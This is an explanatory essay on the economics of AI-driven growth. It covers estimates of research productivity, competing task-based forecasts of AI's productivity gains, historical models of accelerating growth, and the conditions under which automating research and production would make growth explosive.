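For AI, the value of r for software matters most, since it helps determine whether AI systems that improve their own programs can keep accelerating. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They measured its progress by how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. For Stockfish and several other kinds of software, they found values of r near 1. At that value, a lasting doubling of research effort eventually doubles the software's efficiency.

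Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied frontier AI and found a higher range, 1.2 to 1.8. The most recent estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, is about 1, because they assume that A and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio of their growth rates 1. They assume A triples because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. They assume research effort triples because the leading companies' staff and the computing available for experiments have both grown about that fast.

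The growth rates of A and of research effort are both uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that A grows tenfold a year once improvements after the initial training are included. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1. Their own illustration would give a lower r of 0.85, because the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of staff growth range from twofold to threefold a year. If staff were the only input and A tripled each year, twofold staff growth would give an r of 1.6.

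AI companies publish little that would narrow this range. Their staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and no public figures show how much they spend on running AI systems that do research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, R may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. R would then no longer be growing steadily, which the ratio requires.

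Chess has better records, but even there the right measure of research is unclear. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. When a field is new, the narrow count grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower estimate of r. Programmers also benefit from faster computers and advances in neighbouring fields. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, a technique that came largely from outside computer chess.

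More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues tested whether a model explains technical progress better when it includes research effort than when it leaves it out (λ = 0). Often no measure of effort improved the fit significantly. When effort and technology both rise smoothly, a simple time trend fits almost as well, so the data cannot show how much of the progress research caused. An r near 1 for software is therefore a rough guess. It also comes mostly from programs much simpler than frontier AI, which may improve in different ways.

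### Would r be the same for AI researchers?

Even a precise estimate of r from historical data would describe human researchers, and a fast-growing human workforce differs from a fast-growing number of AI researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2025) argue that research productivity may have fallen partly because less able people entered research. If the most able people became researchers first, average ability would fall as the workforce grew, even if ideas were no harder to find.

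Bloom and colleagues designed their measure to allow for a decline in researchers' average ability, since less able researchers should earn less and so add less to effective research effort. But wages may not reflect research ability closely enough, because pay also depends on what other employers offer, and a good engineer may be a mediocre inventor. Suppose measured research effort grew by 4 percent a year, but true effort grew by only 3 percent because average ability fell. If technology grew by 1.28 percent a year, r would be 0.43 instead of 0.32.

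The higher value would be the better guide to AI research, because the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. But identical copies might try the same things, which would lower λ. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of one partly because they expect duplication to matter less when research expands gradually. They accept that it could matter if a country tried to double its research in a single year, and companies could add AI researchers even faster than that. Sequeira and Neves's 2020 review of earlier estimates, cited by Erdil and colleagues, also suggests fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time. Higher average ability would raise r, more duplication would lower it, and the historical data do not show which effect would be larger.

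Spillovers between fields are another reason to doubt that r would stay the same. Chip designers use advances in optics, chemistry and materials science, but the people who made those advances aren't counted as chip researchers. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help raises measured research productivity, so it cannot explain why research productivity fell. This defends their main finding well, unless the help became scarcer over time, but spillovers still affect the estimate of r. If a third of the growth in chip density came from other fields, the r of chip research alone would be about 3.3 instead of 5.

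How much this matters depends on where AI does the research. If AI sped up only chip research, help from other fields would arrive no faster than before, and 3.3 would be the better figure to use. If it sped up all the fields that chip designers depend on, the combined effect could be closer to 5. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

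Spillovers are common enough to make good cases hard to find. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, for which William Nordhaus had assembled a long historical series. They gave up because cheaper light came from electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and they did not know how to count all the research behind them. The published paper therefore covers the cases where research and results were easiest to match, and these cases may not be typical.

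### What counts as an idea

Several critics object to measuring ideas by percentage growth. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the finding depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow produces constant exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 version, also questions that benchmark. If plant breeders add two bushels an acre to corn yields every year, annual growth falls from 2.5 percent when yields are 80 bushels to 1.25 percent when they reach 160, although the breeders achieve as much as before.

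Bloom and colleagues accept that they chose their definition for convenience, and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The fall is smaller if gains are measured in absolute terms instead of percentages. US TFP roughly tripled over the period they studied, so the absolute gain in TFP per researcher fell about twelvefold, compared with 41-fold for the percentage gain. For chips, the absolute gain per researcher rose. Each effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971, even though the percentage gain per researcher was 18 times smaller.

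Growth theory needs the percentage version, because living standards keep rising by 2 percent a year only if each year's gain is larger than the last. The value of r is the same under either definition of research productivity, because it compares the growth rates of technology and research effort directly, but it does depend on how technology is measured. If the usefulness of a chip rose with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would grow half as fast as density, and r would be 2.5 instead of 5. Chess programs pose the same problem, because players measure strength in rating points while Erdil and colleagues measure savings in computing. For AI research, the relevant measure would be how much an improvement adds to the research that AI systems can do, and nobody has a long record of that.

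Other critics accept that growth per researcher has fallen but doubt that this is because ideas have become harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that is harder to keep at speed, either because the road has become rougher or because the engine needs repair. If the problem is the engine, meaning how people organise and fund research, AI companies might avoid it, and the historical r would be too low for them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. In that case, researchers might be as inventive as ever while fewer of their inventions reached the market, and AI researchers could produce many inventions that raise TFP less than their number suggests.

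Problems with selling inventions could explain part of the fall in the whole economy's research productivity, since TFP rises only when firms use new ideas. They are a less convincing explanation for chips, because manufacturers adopted denser chips quickly and sold them in enormous numbers, yet each doubling of density took more research than the last.

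## What AI adds to growth if it invents little

The value of r matters for AI's effect on growth only if AI does research. Several widely cited forecasts leave that possibility out. They treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper, as the spreadsheet did for bookkeeping, while people keep inventing at the same pace.

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year, and its firms spend ten years adopting an AI tool that makes them 5 percent more productive. Growth averages about 2.5 percent during those ten years. By year eleven, every firm that can profit from the tool has it, so growth returns to 2 percent, but output stays 5 percent higher than it would have been without the tool. Economists call this a level effect. The tool would have a growth effect, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate, only if it kept improving or spreading to new tasks fast enough to add the same percentage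 to output every year.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares AI with two earlier technologies that raised growth temporarily. US labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007 as firms adopted digital technology, and by 1 percent in the decade after that. When electricity spread through European industry, growth rose from 1.8 percent before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s and early 1930s, then fell to 1.4 percent. If AI resembles these waves, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade. But both waves also brought new products, so this range probably overstates the gain from cheaper production alone.

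### Adding up the savings

Another way to forecast the gain is to add up savings task by task, using a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If tasks that account for 5 percent of an economy's costs become 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 percent more output with the same inputs, which is a rise in TFP of about 0.5 percent. The theorem is exact only for very small changes, and it assumes competitive markets in which prices reflect costs.

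Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to AI. The paper first circulated in April 2024, a few months before Daron Acemoglu shared the Nobel prize in economics for work on institutions. Its central calculation multiplies four numbers:

rise in A over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

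A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes, by either replacing or helping the worker. The study found that about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, are exposed.

A firm may still lose money by using AI for an exposed task. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that US firms would profit from automating only 23 percent of the computer vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu applied their figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks (23 percent of the 20 percent that are exposed).

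For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. ChatGPT had made professionals 40 percent more productive at writing, and an AI assistant had made customer service workers 14 percent more productive, so the average is 27 percent. AI saves labour in these tasks but not the cost of the office or the equipment, so the last step multiplies by labour's share of the costs, 53.5 percent:

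0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. The April 2024 draft put labour's share at 57 percent, which gave a TFP gain of 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reprints the abstract with that earlier figure. If capital's share is one third, the extra capital that higher TFP attracts would eventually bring the gain in output to about 1 percent.

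Acemoglu considers even this too high. The experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily, but in many later uses the right decision will depend on context, and AI will have no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu's estimate was still about 0.55 percent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

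Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in June 2024 and found a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table uses the inputs compared in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows the result of Acemoglu's calculation when only that row's input is changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input changed |
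|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

In proportional terms, the share of tasks exposed to AI explains nearly half of the gap, and the share of those tasks worth automating explains another third. The difference in labour's share explains very little, and exists only because Aghion and Bunel kept the value from Acemoglu's draft.

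Acemoglu's estimate of exposure had better support in 2024 than Aghion and Bunel's. Two studies that rated individual tasks had put the exposed share at 18.5 and 19.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who studied the abilities that jobs require and did not weight the result by GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume weighting would make little difference.

Their argument about profitability is stronger. Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23 percent at the prices of the time, so keeping it for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. If its cost falls by 22 percent a year, as the cost of computing had recently done, firms could profitably automate about half of the exposed vision tasks after ten years. If the cost halves every year, the share rises to about 80 percent.

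The remaining difference is that Acemoglu leaves out an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, because it tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel include it, and also use a later figure for customer service, where the gain had grown to about 25 percent as workers got used to the assistant.

Aghion and Bunel combine the lowest and highest plausible values of each input and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which puts Acemoglu's forecast at the very bottom. These annual figures also depend on the whole gain arriving within ten years. Factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, because they first had to replace the single rotating shaft that drove all their machines with a separate motor for each machine. If AI's 6.8 percent gain took thirty years, it would add only about 0.2 points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected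 Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) therefore combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on how quickly comparable technologies spread.

### The 2024 inputs against later evidence

Both papers are forecasts from the first half of 2024, based on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier, and their figures for the saving per task now look low. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions to do either alone or with one of 13 language models. People with a model finished faster, so they earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, and their work received higher grades. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by a further 8 percent.

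Merali puts these results into Acemoglu's formula and gets a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times the original estimate. Much of that increase comes from changes to the calculation. Merali drops the 23 percent and assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task, because running it costs almost nothing next to a professional's wage. Merali also projects that AI will make workers 175 percent more productive on average over the decade, and enters 175 percent as the cost saving, but no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64 percent less time for the same work, and with that saving the formula gives a gain of 7 percent. The gain would be about 12 percent if the economy used the cheaper tasks enough to keep their share of spending the same.

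The measured 81 percent corresponds to saving 45 percent of the time. If that were the only change to Acemoglu's inputs, the ten-year gain would rise from 0.66 to 1.1 percent. Larger savings per task therefore do little to close the gap with Aghion and Bunel unless firms also use AI for many more tasks.

Merali's experiment may understate what AI can do, because participants could only exchange text with a chatbot. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but AI agents can now carry out those steps themselves. Participants also did not make full use of the models' ability. On analytical tasks, the best models scored more than 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, but people who used a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong. Firms would gain more from the strongest models by handing them whole tasks,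 which would also save more labour than the experiment measured.

Ordinary workplaces show smaller effects. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed earnings and hours very little. This is indirect evidence about productivity, since a worker may produce more for the same pay and hours.

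Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, based its own estimate on what people use Claude for. It used the same accounting framework as Acemoglu and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). People use an AI model mainly for work it does well, so savings on those tasks may be larger than on other exposed tasks.

The share of tasks for which firms will use AI is the hardest input to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They find little effect on national productivity so far, although Imas sees the first signs of one in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present scenarios to 2030 in which the affected share of tasks ranges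 from 20 to 50 percent, and firms' use of AI within those tasks from 20 to 60 percent. Acemoglu's 20 and 23 percent are close to the bottom of these ranges, even though they are meant to cover a full decade.

### What the formula leaves out

Both forecasts assume that people keep making the same things and inventing at the same pace. Aghion and Bunel assume this because their note covers only production, and they say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Acemoglu assumes it because the effects of invention seem unlikely to arrive within ten years.

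*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, starts from the four channels through which Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu's estimate counts two of them: automating more tasks and giving workers tools that make them better at the tasks they keep. A third is the creation of new tasks, but Acemoglu doubts that anyone can identify them yet. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him asking, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu granted that AI might revolutionize science and lead to countless new materials and products, but thought this unlikely, in part because few companies used AI and productive use would spread slowly.

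Acemoglu has since added a reason that concerns the industry's choices more than the technology's limits. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay from July 2026, argues that AI companies are too intent on replacing workers to build tools that would help workers do new things. The essay predicts that within ten years AI will be able to completely take over less than 5 percent of work. It compares AI with speech recognition, where a commercial program reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software kept consumers from benefiting much for two decades.

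That history supports the claim that adoption is slow, but it has little bearing on whether AI can invent. By 2026 AI was clearly doing research. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as evidence that an explosion in AI's capabilities has begun. They still consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Discoveries also take time to reach production, and Aghion and Bunel note that laboratories must still test the millions of new materials AI suggests. Acemoglu's timing could therefore prove right even though AI has turned out to be good at research.

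The stronger objection is that the formula leaves out what an invention later makes possible. Aghion and Bunel give the example of better glass polishing, which led to microscopes and the discovery of germs. Hulten's theorem would have valued the improvement by glass polishing's small share of the economy's costs and left out the gains to medicine.

Even a modest contribution to research could outweigh the entire gain Acemoglu estimates from cheaper tasks, which is 0.66 percent over ten years. If AI permanently made researchers 10 percent more productive, the effect would be the same as raising research effort by 10 percent. With λ at one, r at 0.32 and technology initially growing by 1.28 percent a year, technology would be 1 percent more advanced after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and eventually 3.1 percent more advanced.

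This too would be a level effect. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's help with research to raise growth permanently, but it would do so only if φ were one.

### Ten percent once, or one point every year

The 6.8 percent rise in TFP that Aghion and Bunel estimate would raise output by about 10 percent once capital had grown to match. The table compares a one-time gain of that size, spread evenly over ten years, with a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent. Output starts at 100 in every case.

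| Year | Growth of 2% | One-time gain of 10% over ten years | Growth of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |

The two economies with AI are almost identical for the first ten years. The first grows at 2.98 percent a year because its one-time gain of 10 percent is spread over the decade, and the second grows at 3 percent. In year eleven, the first falls back to 2 percent growth, while the second continues at 3 percent. By year 30 the second economy is 22 percent larger, and the ratio of its size to the first's grows by about 1 percent every year after that.

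## When output can pay for more researchers

In semi-endogenous models, economic growth can rise permanently only if the growth rate of research effort does too. In the examples so far, population and people's choice of career have determined that rate. Growth behaves differently if more output produces more researchers, because better technology then raises output, the extra output leads to more research, and that research improves technology again.

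*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation adds as many units to labour, capital and skills as the previous generation produced. If technology stays at one, output doubles each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If technology grows in the same way as the other stocks, output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764, because the larger stocks of labour, capital and skills are combined with better technology.

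### When more food meant more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models the earliest version of this loop. Farmers work a fixed amount of land, so each person produces less as the population grows. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Better technology therefore raises the population in the long run but leaves income per person unchanged. If land receives a third of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people.

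More people produce more ideas, which completes the feedback loop. Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that everyone can use the invention. In the simplest version, φ and λ are both one, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to the size of the population.

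Kremer tested this prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. In the best-fitting line, population grows by about 0.52 percent a year for every billion people alive. The table compares this rule with the estimates.

| Year | Population, millions | Growth until next estimate, percent a year | Growth according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
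| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The rule accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth across 37 periods, but most of that fit comes from the last few centuries, when growth rates were large. Population was growing slightly faster in 4000 BC than in AD 1, when there were 24 times as many people. Averaged over longer periods, growth did accelerate, from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600. But by Kremer's figures, the average population was about 13 times as large in the second period, so the rule implies that growth should have risen thirteenfold, and it only doubled.

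Kremer's second test compares regions that were isolated from each other, so it does not depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the Old World and the Americas. The Old World was in fact the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that this order had a 1 in 120 probability of arising by chance.

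The simple model fits the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the differences between them. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if population grows by 3.35 percent a year per billion people, more than six times the rate in the first test. At that rate, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with 0.36 in Kremer's figures. Differences in land quality may explain some of the gap.

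### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman's paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) uses output instead of population. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman fits an equation in which the growth rate depends on output raised to some power, with random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. The best estimate of the power is 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Any power above zero makes growth explosive. In the preferred version, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way.

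Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if the economy exhausts the natural resources it depends on.

Recent growth falls well short of the fitted curve. If output were on course to become infinite in 2047, it should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Instead, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year. When Roodman fitted the equation only to earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next, output was unusually high relative to the forecasts in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and unusually low in recent decades. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like more than a continuation of the older trend, and the steady growth since then looks like a departure from it.

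In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued a long-standing trend, and argues that a one-off transition fits at least as well. Roodman replied in the discussion of the essay that any positive effect of size on growth leads to a singularity, even one weaker than the full proportionality Kremer proposed. That is mathematically right, but Kremer's long averages, which do support a positive effect, cannot distinguish continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and then of industry.

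The early data may not be good enough to settle the question. Both Kremer and Roodman rely heavily on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* describes the atlas's figures before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries. Kremer considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built acceleration into their estimates, but they seem to have expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off, which would make a smooth acceleration harder to find. Roodman raised and lowered the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and the projected explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. This check covers the possibility that the early figures are all too high or all too low, but not that their pattern over time is wrong.

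### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's full model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. Families can have only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow, while technology improves faster and faster as the number of people rises. Eventually population cannot keep up, and income per person rises above subsistence. At high incomes people have fewer children, partly because higher wages make their time more valuable and partly because they spend more on educating each child, so more output stops producing more people. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

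One model can therefore account for both periods. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that semi-endogenous models are consistent with the steady growth since 1880, but also allow growth to accelerate when more output increases the population. The historical data are too poor to predict the date of the next growth explosion, but this argument does not depend on good data. If output could again pay for more researchers, this time in the form of machines, higher output would again lead to more research, which would raise output further.

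### Machines that take over tasks

Economists usually model automation with tasks, an approach that goes back to Joseph Zeira's 1998 paper *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. Suppose production consists of three tasks, and output is

Y = A × (task 1 × task 2 × task 3)^(1/3)

If machines do the first task and people divide their time equally between the other two, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). This is the Cobb-Douglas form with α equal to one third. If machines also do the second task, α rises to two thirds. So α, the exponent on capital, is the share of tasks that machines do.

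Doubling capital raised output by 26 percent before the second task was automated, and raises it by 59 percent afterwards. Output can buy more machines but no longer brings more people, so automation gives more weight to capital, the input that can grow with the economy. Automation also increases the long-run effect of better technology, 1/(1 − α), so a 1 percent rise in A eventually raises output by 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

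These results assume that θ between tasks is exactly one. If it is lower, the tasks that people still do hold growth back more.

### The condition for explosive growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the task model to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first circulated in 2017. In their model machines do a share f of the tasks in research, and people do the rest:

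R = K^f × (human researchers)^(1−f)

Suppose the population is constant, so that lasting growth can come only from the loop. A 1 percent rise in technology then has three effects in turn:

1. Capital eventually rises by 1/(1 − α) percent.
2. Research effort rises by f/(1 − α) percent, because machines do only a share f of research.
3. Technology eventually rises by r times that amount, or f × r/(1 − α) percent.

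The last number is the gain of the loop. If it is 0.5, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If it is 1.1, each round is larger than the one before. Growth is therefore explosive when

f × r / (1 − α) > 1

If the gain is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate even though the population is constant, as in Romer's model.

The same formula describes the older loop between food and people. People did all the research, so f was one. Land was the only input that output could not increase, so land's share of income replaces labour's in the formula. With a land share of one third, today's r of 0.32 would give a gain of 0.96, slightly too low for explosive growth. If the loop did cause population growth to accelerate, either land's share was smaller or r was higher. Kremer uses the historical pattern and modern growth rates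 to get values of λ and φ that imply an r of 2. That is probably too high for the modern economy, because it assumes research effort grows only as fast as population, but the share of people doing research has also risen.

### The 2026 proof

Following a 1 percent change around the loop shows where the condition comes from, but it does not prove that technology becomes infinite in finite time, because capital and ideas both keep changing while each round takes effect. The original paper included a proof, but Philip Trammell found an error in it and supplied a correct one. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed and gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. He published the model's answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), where he wrote that he wished he had come up with it himself in 2017.

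Leaving out wear, and with a constant population, the economy follows two equations:

change in K = constant × A × K^α

change in A = constant × K^(fλ) × A^φ

They are awkward to combine because K appears in the equation for its own growth, and so does A. The proof removes this difficulty by measuring both on a different scale. Let u = K^(1−α) and v = A^(1−φ). A small rise in K raises u by (1 − α) × K^(−α) times as much, and multiplying the first equation by that factor cancels the K^α. The same step cancels the A^φ in the second equation, which leaves

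change in u = constant × v^n, where n = 1/(1 − φ)

change in v = constant × u^m, where m = fλ/(1 − α)

Each quantity now grows only because of the other, and m times n is the gain of the loop.

The next step is to find an equation for v alone. The published proof differentiates the second equation, but dividing it by the first is quicker and gives the same result. The division shows how much v rises for each small rise in u. Adding up those rises shows that v^(n+1) becomes proportional to u^(m+1) once both are large. Writing u in terms of v then gives

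change in v = constant × v^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

A quantity that follows such an equation becomes infinite in finite time if the exponent is above one. Here that means m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1, so the gain must exceed one.

Wear on capital does not change the result, because it removes a fixed fraction of the stock each year, while the investment that better technology makes possible grows ever faster and eventually exceeds that loss.

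### How much automation it would take

For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.32. Suppose labour's share of income is 0.6, slightly less than the two thirds used so far. If machines did every research task, f would be one and the gain would be 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Because this is below one, automating all research would not be enough for explosive growth. It would still double the long-run growth rate, because successive rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.53), or about 2.1 times the first effect. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.69 percent a year instead of 0.32 percent.

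To reach the threshold, machines would also have to do more of the production. With all research automated, labour's share would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.32, which means automating about 47 percent of the production tasks that people now do. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r.

| r | Gain if all research is automated | Production tasks to automate as well | Production tasks to automate if only half of research is automated |
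|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 58% | 79% |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | 47% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | none | 50% |
| 1 | 1.67 | none | 17% |

The answer varies widely across existing estimates of r. Trammell and Korinek report that Ekerdt and Wu get an r of about 0.6 after correcting for the declining average ability of researchers. At that value, automating research alone would bring the economy exactly to the threshold. These estimates cover research across the whole economy. The loops in which AI improves its own software and hardware have their own values of r.

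Crossing the threshold would not make growth fast immediately. Suppose the gain is 1.1, λ is one and technology is growing by 1.28 percent a year. Even if capital always kept pace with output, technology would take about 250 years to become infinite. With a gain of 2, it would take about 25 years. Capital takes time to build, so both would actually take longer.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same threshold from a model in which firms buy research directly with output. With r at 0.32, growth explodes if the exponent on capital, including AI workers, is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as a strong argument for expecting very fast growth because the exponent would be close to one if AI could do nearly all jobs. They give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by growth of at least 30 percent a year, will happen by the end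 of the century.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) are more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. They used US data to simulate three ways AI could help research, and found that growth would explode only with unlikely combinations of parameters. But they considered only the automation of research, because they regarded AI that could do any human job as science fiction. Their conclusion is consistent with the gain of 0.53 above, but does not cover the case where machines also take over production.

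### Machines that build machines

Automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research does. As machines take over production, 1 − α approaches zero, so the gain rises above one for any positive r, as long as machines do at least some of the research. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research.

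If no task needs people, machines can make more machines. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and the stock of machines grows exponentially even without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if the economy saved 20 percent of its income, output would grow by about 30 percent a year with no improvement in technology. They assume that an AI system as productive as the average US worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which would cost about $15,000 in hardware.

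That result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. The $15,000 pays for computing, but a machine that builds houses or repairs pipes also needs a body. In the same model, growth before subtracting wear is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. At $100,000 per worker, growth would be about 8 percent a year, which is far above today's rate in rich countries but well below 30 percent.

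Natural resources would slow this growth but not necessarily stop it. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent. If machines did all the work in production but land and other resources kept a 5 percent share, output would grow 20 times as fast as TFP, compared with one and a half times today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then produce 20 percent growth in output. Growth could also become explosive with machines doing only about 16 percent of research tasks, because resources would replace labour as the input that output cannot buy, making the threshold 0.05 = f × 0.32. However, resources would eventually limit output if they became much harder to replace as they grew scarce.

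Machines might learn to make other machines before they can make everything that people consume. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people, with α at one third. Consumption would then grow by 10 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that labour's share of income from making consumer goods would stay constant in this case, so fast growth does not require workers' share to collapse. This result relies on θ being exactly one in the consumer industries.

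Full automation could also arrive without a sudden breakthrough in AI. No firm will buy a machine that does a worker's job at four times the worker's wage. But if wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 70 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, as long as machines could do all human work at some cost.

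### When only research is automated

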